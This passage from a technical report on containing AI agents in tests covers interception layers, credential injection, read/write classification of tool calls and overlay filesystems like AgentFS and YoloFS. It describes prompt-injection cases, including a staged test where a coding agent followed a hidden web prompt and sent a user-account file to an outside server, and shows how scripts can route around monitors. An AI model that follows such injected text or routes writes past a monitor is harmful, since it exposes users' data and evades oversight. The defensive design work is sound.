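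In return, the host can read web requests from any program, including a script the agent has just written. Microsoft's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from a project that secures traffic between agents, gives similar reasons for choosing a transparent proxy over a code library: the proxy works with any programming language and needs no changes to existing agents.

The network proxy misses changes to local files and calls to local MCP servers that exchange messages with the harness without using the network. It also receives each request in the service's own format, so its developer has to learn what every address and field means.

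A tool host could break one rule in Gaikwad's draft. A fully protocol-aware transparent proxy in front of a single MCP server must not fabricate replies, because the client believes it is talking to that server. The rule appears in a passage on handling server failures, but taken literally it would also forbid virtual writes. A host that uses virtual writes while acting as such a proxy could not claim to conform to the draft, and its operator should state in the test record that the replies were fabricated.

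### The operating system

Programs have to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or send data over the network. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator run small, verified programs inside the kernel when such requests occur. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to follow an agent and every program it starts, directly or indirectly. It also attaches to the encryption library to read the agent's exchanges with its model before encryption or after decryption.

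In one test of AgentSight, a coding agent was asked to build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence in 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed them to a second model, which identified an attack. This was a single staged case. AgentSight only observes, so it would not have stopped the agent from sending the file.

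Other kernel tools can block an action. Errico considers this the hardest position to evade, because a program would have to break the kernel or run outside the monitored machine. But the kernel handles requests to connect, write and open, which don't show whether the agent is issuing a refund or sending an email, so Errico does not accept kernel monitoring alone as meeting the specification. Kernel monitoring also requires administrator access to the agent's machine.

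Virtual writes at the kernel level are practical for files, where an overlay can redirect the changes. They are not practical for a refund, because the kernel can send or block the encrypted bytes but cannot compose the payment provider's reply.

### The same refund at each layer

The table shows what the host would receive for each of two ways the agent could refund the lamp. For the comparison, the refund tool is an MCP server running on the agent's machine, and no higher layer has stopped the call.

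| Where the host sits | Refund through the named tool | Refund through a script run in the shell |
|---|---|---|
| Harness wrapper | A call to `refund` for 40 dollars, with the customer's complaint in the conversation | The command `python3 fix.py` |
| MCP proxy | A call to `payments__refund` for 40 dollars, without the conversation | Nothing |
| Network proxy | A web request to the provider's refund address, with the amount given as 4000 cents | The same web request |
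| Operating system | A connection to the provider, then a few hundred encrypted bytes | The same, plus the start of Python and the reading of `fix.py` |

The lower the host catches a call, the more routes it covers, but the harder it is to tell what the call means. The shop could set a refund limit of 100 dollars at the MCP proxy in one line, but the script would bypass it. The same limit at the network proxy would apply to both routes, but the developer would have to know that the provider counts in cents. If the host caught only the encrypted bytes, a refund of 40 dollars would look almost identical to one of 400.

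This is why designs combine layers. Errico recommends a wrapper or protocol gateway to interpret calls, with a kernel monitor behind it to catch any it misses. For the shop, an MCP proxy could answer calls to the named tools, a network proxy could answer web requests from the shell, an overlay could capture file changes, and kernel rules could block everything else. The first three need a shared store of virtual writes to keep their replies consistent.

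The layers also have to recognise the same call when it passes through more than one of them. If the MCP proxy has decided to execute a refund, the network proxy must let the resulting request through without virtualising it. AgentSight links events by tracing which program started which, matching text such as file names, and looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response. These methods are useful for reconstructing events but too loose for authorising a payment, because two refunds may fall within the same half-second. A tool host should attach its own identifier to each request it has approved.

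*AgentKernel* (2026) uses the kernel to enforce its decision about a tool call. It evaluates the call's purpose and the origin of its inputs to determine which system calls the tool may make, then installs that list in the kernel before the tool starts. The limits also apply to any program the tool launches, so a malicious tool cannot simply exceed its permissions. However, the stated guarantee covers system calls, so a tool allowed to contact the payment provider might still request 400 dollars instead of 40.

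A shop that rents an agent running entirely on another company's servers cannot use any of the four positions. Errico proposes that the vendor query the shop's policy service before each tool call and wait for its decision. The shop then has to trust the vendor to do so every time. If the vendor doesn't offer this, the shop can still place a host in front of its own ticket and payment systems, which protects those systems but not the others the agent uses.

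### How much delay interception adds

For comparison, *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports delays for a search service that checks permissions before each request, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) reports them for a network relay between an agent and its model provider. The relay carries model traffic rather than tool calls, so its delays are only a rough guide to those of a network host.

| System | What the test measured | Added delay |
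|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Yuan and colleagues) | 1,000 tool calls with a local gateway | Median 8.3 ms; 1% took more than 23.1 ms |
| MCP-Injector (Iannillo and colleagues) | Estimate per tool call | 100 to 500 ms |
| Uppala's proxy | Fetching the tool list on one machine | Median 1.5 ms in the proxy, 2.8 ms in total |
| *Securing the Agent* | Permission-checked search | About 19 ms |
| Relay in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* | Small request to a local stand-in for the provider | Median 3.7 ms as an ordinary program, 5.7 ms in protected hardware |
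| AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | Three coding tasks, three runs each | 0.4 to 4.9% of total running time |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the four positions. MCP-Injector's estimate is particularly rough because average run times with the proxy ranged from 22 seconds shorter to seven seconds longer than without it, mostly because the model's own speed varied. Even half a second is short compared with the 2 to 15 seconds that Iannillo and colleagues give for a typical model turn. In *Securing the Agent*, the identity check took about 14 of the 19 milliseconds and the policy decision took less than one, so an operator who wants a faster host has the most to gain from speeding up caller verification. None of the figures includes the time to compose a realistic virtual reply, which could be much longer if a language model writes it.

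### Why the host holds the credentials

Both refunds in the table end at the payment provider, which moves money only if the request includes a valid key. If the agent's machine holds the key, any route the host misses can lead to a real refund. If only the host holds it, the provider rejects requests that bypass the host, so the shop has some protection even where interception fails. The PocketOS agent's request would have failed if there had been no working token on its machine.

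Gaikwad calls this arrangement credential injection and recommends it as the default for most proxies. The proxy holds the keys for the servers behind it and adds the right one to each request it forwards. Gaikwad advises against forwarding the client's own token because of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad powers uses them for someone who isn't authorized to use them. A proxy can also exchange the client's token for one that works only with a particular server.

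The draft makes an exception for transparent proxies and recommends forwarding the client's token, because the real service is meant to identify the client. Forwarding the token is a poor fit for a tool host because it leaves the agent with a working key. The shop could instead give the agent a dummy key in the right format and have the network proxy substitute the real one in requests it executes. The agent's scripts would run unchanged, and the provider would reject any request that bypassed the proxy because it would carry the dummy key.

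Credential injection prevents attacks that misuse a forwarded token, but the host can itself become a confused deputy, because it has broad powers and acts for an agent that other people can mislead. Gaikwad's claim that credential injection avoids confused deputy attacks entirely is therefore too strong. In one of Errico's examples, an agent with access to a database follows advice in an error message to delete a table. Moving the database password to the host would not prevent this if the host then executed the command. The host still has to check each call, and its keys should have narrow powers in case it allows a harmful one. Errico suggests issuing a key for each action, limited to that operation, where the service supports it.

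Keys protect only the services that require them. An agent can submit a public web form without one, and it may be able to open an account of its own. It may also find a forgotten key on its machine, so the operator should search there for credentials before the first run. The host must also remove keys from replies and error messages, because a service's error text may repeat the failed request, including the real key.

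## Telling reads from writes

A tool host can refuse, virtualise or hold a write only if it first identifies the call as a write. It normally passes reads to the real system, because the agent needs real data. If the host misclassifies the 40-dollar refund as a read, it adds the shop's payment key and forwards the request, bypassing the simulator and the outbox, and the refund goes through. Containment therefore depends on the host classifying the call correctly before running it, using only the call itself and whatever information it has about the tool.

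### What MCP annotations state

An MCP server can describe how each of its tools behaves in short fields called annotations. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog explains the four optional annotations that describe a tool's effects.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | Accurate value for a tool that emails customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | False |
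| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | True | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | True |

Only `readOnlyHint` separates reads from writes. A host that relied on `destructiveHint` would let the email through. Sending an email only adds a message, so the tool's developer can truthfully mark it as non-destructive, even though nobody can recall the message. An idempotent tool can also perform writes. Marking ticket 5121 as resolved twice has the same result as doing it once, but the first call still changes the ticket.

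The defaults for missing annotations are cautious, so a tool without annotations counts as a destructive write. False annotations are a harder problem, since a server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that couldn't be trusted. The project decided to call every annotation a hint.

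The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the draft of the next revision keeps that rule. The documentation for the project's C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, states more explicitly that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. Each client has to decide which servers to trust, and most trust any server the user has installed, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

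A tool host is a client of the real servers, so the rule applies to it too. It can still accept an untrusted server's declaration that a tool writes, since the worst outcome is a needlessly blocked read. But it should ignore a declaration that a tool is read-only and look for other evidence, because a false one could let a real write through.

Many servers have no annotations. Even MCP's own example server, which is meant to show developers how to use the protocol, had them on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the project accepted the change *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026).

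Annotations also describe a whole tool rather than each call to it. One of the Model Context Protocol specification's examples is a tool named `execute_sql`, which runs any database query it receives. One query may count the week's refunds and the next may delete them, so the only safe annotation is "not read-only", which classifies even the counts as writes. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering annotations that a server would work out at runtime, which could solve this for trusted servers.

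A server may also change its tools while running and notify the client of the change. The host should therefore store each classification with a fingerprint of the tool's full definition. If the definition changes, the host should treat the tool as a write until someone has reviewed it again.

### Request methods and operation names

A host can also judge a call by its form. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, describe a gateway that does this. Era by Eon is a product that simulates a company's business systems, such as Zendesk for support tickets and Slack for chat, and the benchmark tested 19 models on ten of them. The gateway sits between the agent and the simulated systems, passes reads and blocks every other call. Its rule has a part for each way the agent can reach a system:

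- A call to an MCP tool is a read if the tool declares that it only reads data. Without that declaration, it is a write.
- A request sent directly to a system's web API is a read if its method is GET or HEAD. Every other request is a write, except for a few POST requests that the product itself uses for searches.
- One tool accepts a complete command for AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. The gateway reads the operation named in the command. If the name begins with a read verb, such as "describe", "list" or "get", the call is a read. Otherwise it is a write.

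All three parts define what counts as a read and treat everything else as a write, so they block unfamiliar calls. The remaining danger is a write that fits the definition of a read.

The gateway can reasonably rely on the declarations because the tools belong to Era's own simulators. If a declaration were wrong, the agent would alter a simulated company and perhaps invalidate the benchmark's precomputed answers. Sadon and colleagues give no error rate for the rule in their description of the gateway. A host mediating access to real systems could use the same default, but it would need better grounds for relying on each declaration.

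A web request with the GET method asks for a page or record, and one with the HEAD method asks only for information about it. By convention neither changes anything, but the developer of a service can break the convention. An "unsubscribe" link in an email, for example, may take effect as soon as something opens it with a GET request. The opposite case, a read sent as POST, is very common. Long search filters do not fit well in a web address, so many services accept them in the body of a POST request. MCP messages sent over the web also use POST, whether the tool reads or writes, so a network proxy that classified requests only by method would treat every MCP call as a write.

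An operation's name is also an imperfect guide to whether it reads or writes. Amazon's `get-session-token` begins with a read verb but issues new temporary credentials. Conversely, `start-query` only starts a search of log files, but a rule based on verbs would probably block it. A company can correct such cases one by one for a platform it knows well, but not for a newly installed tool, in which a function named `get_refund` may issue a refund rather than look one up.

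### Effects in the tool's code

A tool's code is the most direct evidence of what it does. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that searches the code for every operation that could affect files or the network. It produces a synopsis, a short list of effect types such as `fs:write` for writing to a file and `net:write` for sending data over the network. The agent's software compares the synopsis with a policy before each call.

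Their main example is a tool described as only writing text to a file. Its code also sends the tool's name and the length of the text to an outside metrics service. No annotation or operation name would reveal this, but the analysis finds both effects. Hidden reporting would matter more to a tool host in a tool that otherwise only reads, because the host would class the call as a read and run the tool, which would then send its report.

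Code analysis has to cover everything a tool might do, so it can't distinguish a write in the project folder from a write to a system file if the path is supplied when the tool is called. Adam and colleagues therefore have the tool's developer wrap each risky operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual path or network address at runtime. The analysis then confirms that no operation bypasses a sandbox.

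The test replayed recorded sessions of three scenarios, each with a legitimate version and a harmful one. In one scenario, a developer asks an agent to publish a project on GitHub, and in the harmful version one of the files contains a secret key. The combined system made the right decision in all six cases. Analysis alone made one mistake, blocking a legitimate file write because it could not determine the path. An ordinary sandbox around the whole tool server was right in three of the six cases, the same as no protection. Six cases chosen by the designers can't establish an error rate, and the test assumed that a correct policy was always available.

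The approach also needs the tool's source code and its developer's cooperation. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms for Python and JavaScript, the languages of many tool servers. The analysis does not extend into shell commands, databases or web APIs. For web requests, the prototype can only allow or forbid whole domains, so it cannot distinguish reading a social media post from publishing one.

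### Classes that people assign

If the evidence from a tool is weak, a person can decide. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a program that records an agent's run and can later replay it with the recorded replies. If the agent makes a call during a replay that has no recorded reply, the program sorts the call into one of six mutation classes: none, read-only, idempotent write, non-idempotent write, external side effect or unknown. Calls in the first class always run for real. The others, including read-only calls, run only if the operator has set a flag that permits them.

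Developers can declare a class for each tool they write in Python, but this feature is still experimental. NovaFabric puts every MCP call in the unknown class, regardless of its annotations. This is sensible for a replay, where most replies should come from the record anyway. It would be a poor default for a tool host, because an agent that cannot read live tickets through MCP can do very little. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports no new experiments, so there is no measure of how well developers choose the classes.

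*WriteGuard*, by Roe-Meschke and Johnson, explains that Cloudflare, a network and security company, has people assign one of four risk tiers to every tool on its internal MCP servers. Reading a proposed code change is Read Only, marking a notification as read is Minimal Impact, and adding a comment is a Contained Write. Merging the change into the main code is Critical, because at Cloudflare a merge usually triggers a deployment. No annotation from the code-hosting service could supply that information, because it is specific to the company.

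WriteGuard does not deny writes by default. Cloudflare's servers all started as read-only, and the company built WriteGuard so that it could allow writes. An enabled write runs and is labeled as made by an agent. WriteGuard blocks the merge tool because somebody set it to "disabled". The tiers are also based on impact rather than on whether a write can be undone. In Roe-Meschke and Johnson's sample configuration, a tool that sends email is an enabled Contained Write, but for the shop, an email to a customer would belong in the outbox.

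Two of the support agent's calls through the helpdesk's MCP server, a ticket search and a reply to a customer, show the differences most clearly.

| System | Ticket search | Reply to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Era gateway (Sadon and colleagues) | Passes it if the tool declares itself read-only | Blocks it |
| Code analysis with sandboxes (Adam and colleagues) | Follows the policy for the helpdesk's domain | Makes the same decision, since the request goes to the same domain |
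| NovaFabric replay, with no recorded answer (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | Refuses it as unknown, unless the operator has allowed unknown calls | Treats it in the same way |
| WriteGuard (Roe-Meschke and Johnson) | Passes it unchanged | Runs it with an agent label, if the tool is enabled |

Human labels are the best starting point for a tool host, with annotations and code analysis as a check on them. If a tool is labelled "read" but its code sends data to an unfamiliar address, someone should review the label. Labelling takes work, though, because someone has to understand the tools that each new server brings. Cloudflare's portal connected 13 MCP servers in April and now connects 27.

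### Reads that change something

Some calls that return data also change the system. If the support agent opens a message in a shared inbox, the mail server may mark it as read, and a human colleague may then assume that someone has dealt with it. Taking the next item from a queue usually removes or hides it, so an agent in a test could take a real order away from the warehouse. A one-time link, such as a password reset link, stops working after the first visit, so if the agent opens it to see where it leads, the customer can't use it.

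These calls are writes by the definition used here, but annotations and method rules often miss them. A developer may think of `get_message` as a read because its purpose is to return a message. The person labelling the tools should therefore ask whether a call would change the result of a second identical call, or what a colleague would see on opening the same page afterwards.

Sometimes the host can get the data without the side effect. IMAP, a common protocol for reading email, has a form of its fetch command that leaves the message unread, and the host could use that instead. Some queue services let a program look at an item without taking it. A one-time link has no such option, so the host has to refuse the call or hold it for a person to decide.

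### Reads that disclose data

A query sends information to whoever answers it. Suppose the agent searches the web for the customer's full name, her home address and "double charge lamp". The search company now has all three, and nobody can undo the disclosure. An attacker can cause a similar leak by hiding instructions in a ticket for the agent to fetch a web address ending in the customer list. The request is an ordinary GET, and the attacker's server only has to log it to capture the list.

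The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, to prevent data leaks. This is practical for a few calls but not for an agent that makes hundreds. A host can automatically check outgoing queries for customer names or known keys, but an agent can encode or paraphrase the data, so passing the check is only weak evidence that a query is safe.

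The risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. The Model Context Protocol blog uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Researchers demonstrated such an attack with a calendar event containing hidden instructions, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. A web search is harmless in a session that contains only public product descriptions, but the host should treat it as an external effect after the agent has read a customer's file and a stranger's email.

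The safest course in a test is to answer every free-text query from saved pages instead of sending it outside the shop. Reads from the shop's own systems can continue as normal, because the shop already has that data.

### Commands that do not show their effects

Shell commands are the hardest calls to classify. The command `find` lists files, but with the option `-delete` it removes them, and `curl` fetches a web page, but with one extra option it submits a form. A rule based only on the first word of a command would misclassify some uses of both. Adding a list of dangerous options would still not help with `python3 fix.py`, because the script can contain any code.

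No program can tell, for every script, whether it will ever write to a file. Suppose a classifier could. Take any calculation that writes nothing itself, and add a last line that deletes a file. The resulting script writes if and only if the calculation finishes, so the classifier could also tell whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. A classifier can still be right about many ordinary scripts, but it needs a third answer, "unknown", which the host must treat as a write.

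Refusing every unknown command would make a coding agent useless. The alternative is to run the command where its writes cannot affect real systems, and to classify each effect as it occurs. Opening a file for writing and sending a web request are much easier to recognise than the purpose of a script. Adam and colleagues' prototype does this for shell commands. It keeps file changes temporary until the command finishes and routes web requests through a local proxy. The proxy still has to classify each request, so the problems with GET requests and disclosure remain.

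A host can run supposed database reads through an account that has no permission to write. If a query turns out to be a write, the database rejects it. This is simpler than trying to recognise a read by its first word, usually SELECT. In some databases, a query that begins like a read can contain a deletion.

### What a 1% error rate means

If the host mistakes a share *p* of writes for reads, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* writes in a run reaches a real system is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A classifier that correctly identifies 99% of writes would therefore let at least one through in about 39.5% of runs with 50 writes (1 − 0.99^50).

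| Writes taken for reads | 10 writes in a run | 50 writes | 200 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

To keep the chance of misjudging at least one write in a run of 50 below 1%, the host can misjudge at most about one write in 5,000. Showing this with the 95% bound used for leak tests would take about 15,000 writes without an error.

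Errors tend to cluster in particular tools rather than occur independently. Suppose the shop makes 100 runs of 50 writes each, and the host misclassifies 1% of the writes, or 50 in total. If all 50 errors fall in one run, 1% of the runs have a real effect, but if each falls in a different run, half do. A list of the tools the host misclassifies is therefore more useful than the average error rate.

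The opposite mistake is treating a read as a write. If the host refuses a ticket search, the agent can't find the ticket and the task fails. If the host virtualises the search, the agent may get a confirmation instead of a list of tickets. If 1% of reads are blocked, 87% of runs with 200 reads would have at least one failure. But no money moves and no customer gets an email, and the tester can correct the rule and run the task again.

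The two costs determine how sure the host should be. Let *q* be the probability that a call is a write, *L* the cost of executing a write by mistake and *B* the cost of blocking a read by mistake. Executing the call has an expected cost of *qL*, and blocking it costs (1 − *q*)*B*. The host should therefore execute the call only if

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If a blocked read costs 2 dollars in repeated work and an unwanted write costs 500, the limit is 2/502, or about 0.4%. The host would have to be 99.6% sure that the call is a read. If the call might delete a production database, the limit is close to zero.

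In deployment, false alarms can be indirectly dangerous. If the host asks a person to approve every harmless search, that person will soon stop reading the requests, which Adam and colleagues call alert fatigue. After approving 60 searches in a row, the person may also approve the refund that follows without reading it.

Using separate keys for reads and writes reduces the risk without requiring the host to classify calls more accurately. If a service offers read-only keys, the host can use one for every call it classifies as a read and keep the full key for approved writes. The payment provider would then reject a refund that the host had mistaken for a query. A read-only key does not prevent calls that disclose information, and it may not stop calls that use something up, because the service classifies both as reads.

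### Reversible, compensable and irreversible

Once the host has recognised a write, it must still determine how serious the write is. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) proposes that the software between agents and tools classify each call as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and require a higher level of authorisation for the irreversible ones. For the support agent, changing a ticket's priority is reversible, since the agent can change it back. Charging a customer is compensable because the shop can refund her, but sending her an email is irreversible.

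Steinder and Franke give the example of an agent that reads "clean up old records" and calls a deletion tool with a wildcard, which matches many records at once. The same tool might be safe enough for deleting one duplicate, so a label on the tool alone would not show the danger. Their paper is a research agenda and does not test the scale. They consider existing work on controlling tool calls partial, with prototypes but no complete specification.

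The same call can be reversible or irreversible, depending on the circumstances. For example, a deleted file can be restored if last night's backup contains it, but not if the agent created the file this morning.

Reversing actions also depends on having a record of who took them. Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an engineer named Joe, whose background agent closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon while he closes others by hand. Each action is reversible, since anyone can reopen a ticket, but the ticket system records every change under Joe's name, so nobody can tell which tickets to reopen.

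The host should therefore assign the class to each call when it arrives, using facts it can check, such as the age of the latest backup, the number of records affected and whether the service notifies anyone. If it can't establish these facts, it should treat the write as irreversible. A write that was correctly classed as reversible can also become irreversible later. If the agent sets the price of the lamp to 4 dollars at three in the morning, the shop can restore the old price without loss until the first customer places an order.

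## Virtual writes to files and databases

Files are the easiest to virtualise. An operating system handles every file through the same few operations, so a host that responds to those operations correctly can imitate any folder, whatever the folder contains. A database is harder to virtualise because other people are usually using it at the same time and a change to one record can trigger further actions.

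### How an overlay works

An overlay keeps the agent's file changes separate from the real folder. The real folder is the lower layer, or base, which the overlay only reads. The upper layer, or delta, holds the files the agent has created or changed. The agent works in a merged view of the two. When the agent deletes a real file, the overlay leaves the file in place and hides it from the agent with a marker called a whiteout.

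Five rules produce the merged view:

- To read a file, the host looks in the delta first. If the file is there, the host returns that version. If there is a whiteout, it reports that the file does not exist. Otherwise it reads the file from the base.
- To write to a file that exists only in the base, the host copies the file to the delta and changes the copy. Later writes go straight to the copy, and new files go straight into the delta.
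- To delete a file, the host removes any copy from the delta, then adds a whiteout if the base has a file of that name.
- To rename a file, the host creates it in the delta under the new name and deletes the old name by the previous rule.
- To list a folder, the host takes the names in the base, leaves out those with a whiteout and adds the names in the delta. A name in both layers appears once.

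Let *B*(*p*) be the base's version of the file at path *p*, *U*(*p*) the delta's version, and *X* the set of paths with a whiteout. The agent sees *U*(*p*) if the delta has a file at *p*, nothing if *p* is in *X*, and *B*(*p*) otherwise. No rule changes *B*, so the host can discard all the agent's work by deleting the delta. The overlay protects only against file operations that go through it.

If the agent deletes the folder `drafts` and creates a new one with the same name, the listing rule alone would bring back the old contents. To prevent this, the host has to mark the new folder as hiding everything the base holds at that path. A tester can check this by deleting a non-empty folder, creating it again and confirming that its listing is empty.

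The principle is older than AI agents. Sun and colleagues described it in 2005 as one-way isolation, a way to try out untrusted software. The software could read the real system, but its writes stayed in a separate environment until the user accepted or rejected them.

### Three files in AgentFS

AgentFS is an overlay filesystem for agents made by Turso, a database company. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* explains that AgentFS stores the delta in SQLite, which keeps a whole database in a single file. Suppose the support agent runs in AgentFS, in a folder containing `draft.txt`, `october.csv` and `policy.txt`.

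| Agent's action | What AgentFS does | Delta afterwards | Names the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads `policy.txt` | Reads it from the base | Empty | `draft.txt`, `october.csv`, `policy.txt` |
| Adds the lamp refund to `october.csv` | Copies the file, then adds a line to the copy | `october.csv` | The same three |
| Deletes `draft.txt` | Adds a whiteout | `october.csv`, one whiteout | `october.csv`, `policy.txt` |
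| Renames `policy.txt` to `rules.txt` | Creates `rules.txt` and adds a whiteout for the old name | `october.csv`, `rules.txt`, two whiteouts | `october.csv`, `rules.txt` |

The real folder still has its three original files, and the real `october.csv` has no line for the lamp. One command lists the differences. The operator can discard them by deleting the session's database file, but has to apply them by hand or with a script to keep them. Two sessions can start from the same folder without affecting each other, because each has its own delta.

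Turso gives the example of a 10 GB project in which 1 MB of changes takes up about 1 MB in the delta. That holds only if the changed files are small, because the first write to a file copies the whole file. Appending one line to a 2 GB log would add 2 GB to the delta.

The base is also a live folder that other people can edit. If a clerk edits `policy.txt` before the agent has written to it, the agent's next read returns the clerk's version. But if the clerk edits `october.csv` after the agent's first write to it, the agent keeps seeing its own older copy. The merged view can then combine files from different times, such as a new policy and an outdated refund list. Repeatable test runs require a base that nobody else edits.

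AgentFS overlays only the working folder. Turso says this alone does not stop an agent from writing elsewhere, so on Linux AgentFS also makes most of the remaining filesystem read-only. A few places stay writable, including the temporary folder `/tmp` and the folders `~/.claude`, `~/.local` and `~/.npm` in the user's home directory. Writes there change the actual filesystem. If an agent installs a faulty program in `~/.local`, the program will remain after the operator discards the session, and it may run the next time somebody uses the machine. The operator should put these folders on the declared list of exceptions to containment, or use Turso's option that disables the default writable folders.

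An overlay does not catch network traffic either. In one workflow that Turso suggests, the agent finishes by pushing its code to a remote repository. The push reaches the real repository, even though all the earlier file changes were virtual.

### Staging and snapshots in YoloFS

Protecting a single folder misses much of the damage that agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the 207 with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, about 42% involved harm outside the project folder. Among those with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover in 40%. People are more likely to report serious accidents than trivial ones, so these figures do not show how often agents cause damage.

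YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built in response, covers the machine's whole filesystem. It runs on Linux and serves as the root directory for each agent command, so the command cannot access the underlying files directly. YoloFS keeps the contents of changed files in a store, each under a number. A map in memory links each path to a numbered file, a real file or nothing, and a journal lists every change to the map in order.

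When the agent renames a real file, YoloFS only records in the map that the new path leads to the real file at the old path, and that the old path now leads to nothing. OverlayFS, the overlay built into Linux, copies the file's contents instead, so renaming a 2 GB video means copying 2 GB.

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. If the agent later writes to a file it had changed before the marker, YoloFS puts the new version in a new numbered file and keeps the old one. To go back to a snapshot, YoloFS replays the journal up to that point and installs the resulting map. It keeps the abandoned steps, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake, and the user can still see what went wrong. At the end, only the user can apply or discard the changes.

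Snapshots can't help with a secret that the agent has already read. YoloFS therefore lets the user choose paths that require permission. When a command tries to access one of them, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user. The user can save the answer as a rule for that path, and the rule applies to every command. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

### Commands with hidden damage

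Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects to test whether an agent would use the snapshots. In each project, an ordinary command does hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deletes documentation, and a packaging command deletes the source code. In three projects, the agent could find the cause by reading a single script. In the others, the cause was in scripts called by other scripts or in a compiled program. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran every task with and without YoloFS. With YoloFS, it received a list of changed files after each command, but no instruction to look for damage.

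Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 projects and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it detected the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot in eight projects. In the remaining three, it treated the damage as part of the task. One deployment script copied the source folder to a new location and then deleted the original. Claude Code detected this but treated it as normal. The real files survived in all 11 projects because YoloFS had not yet applied any changes to them.

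The real files survive because of the design, but the agent's ability to correct itself is much less certain. The agent succeeded in 8 of 11 tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 39% to 94%. Zhong and colleagues also limited the projects to 10 to 41 lines of code so that the agent could inspect them easily. An agent can easily notice two deleted documents in a list of four changes, but it might miss them among the thousands of files that a large build produces.

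The list of changed files also alters the experiment, because a directly invoked agent would not receive it. Here it apparently reduced the number of failures from ten to three. A tester who wants to know how an agent behaves in production should give the list only to the reviewer.

Three other coding agents ran the same 11 tasks without YoloFS. GitHub's Copilot let the damage happen in ten, and Google's Gemini CLI in nine. OpenAI's Codex asked for permission in every task, but its request showed only the command. Zhong and colleagues did not count that as a success, since a user who reads "run the formatter outside the sandbox" has no reason to refuse.

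### The 112 routine tasks

A second experiment measured how often each system interrupts its user during harmless work. Zhong and colleagues combined 18 operations, such as reading, copying and searching, with five to seven paths each, making 112 tasks. Some paths were inside the project, some were outside it, and some went through a symbolic link, a small file that points to another path. A program acting as the user approved every request and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could.

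| System | Tasks passed | Tool calls per task | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.9 | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's permission requests by more than half without reducing its success, but Codex made no more requests than Claude Code did with YoloFS. Codex needed more tool calls because it tried commands in a sandbox first and repeated those that failed. YoloFS made no requests for tasks inside the project and about 0.9 per task for those that went outside it, so its average depends on how many tasks leave the project. A team whose agents constantly edit system settings would get more interruptions than the average in the table.

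The experiment counted interruptions but couldn't test whether people would make better decisions, because the simulated user approved everything. To make the comparison fair, the agents were told to use shell commands, so the results provide little evidence about the built-in file tools that agents would normally use as well.

The protection adds little time. YoloFS read and wrote a 1 GB file at speeds within 2% of those of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. In a longer test that built the Linux kernel and applied a series of changes to it, YoloFS took 3.5 seconds more than Ext4, which it spent applying over 100,000 files at the end. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS on that test. In a separate test, OverlayFS stopped working at about 50 snapshots, because each snapshot adds a layer and Linux limits the length of the command that lists the layers.

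### Copying the workspace for every command

Cordon gets a similar result without a special filesystem, so it can run on macOS as well as Linux. It stores the agent's changed files in a separate directory, with a list that links each real path to a changed file or a deletion marker (Chen, Dong and colleagues, *Cordon*, 2026). Before a shell command runs, Cordon copies the real working folder to a temporary one and applies the listed changes. The command can write only to the temporary folder. Cordon then finds the files the command created, changed or deleted and adds them to the list.

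If the whole workspace is copied before each command, larger workspaces make every command slower to start, even one that only prints the date. If the folder holds 10 GB and the disk can copy half a gigabyte per second, each copy takes 20 seconds. An agent that runs 50 commands would spend almost 17 minutes waiting for copies. An overlay avoids this because it copies only the files that the agent changes.

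To keep the sandbox's snapshots small, Chen and colleagues leave out several folders, including `.git`, where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history, and `node_modules`, where JavaScript projects keep the packages they depend on. Leaving them out can change what a command does. Without `.git` in the temporary copy, `git status` reports that there is no repository. Tests that need a package from `node_modules` may fail, and the agent may waste time fixing code that works.

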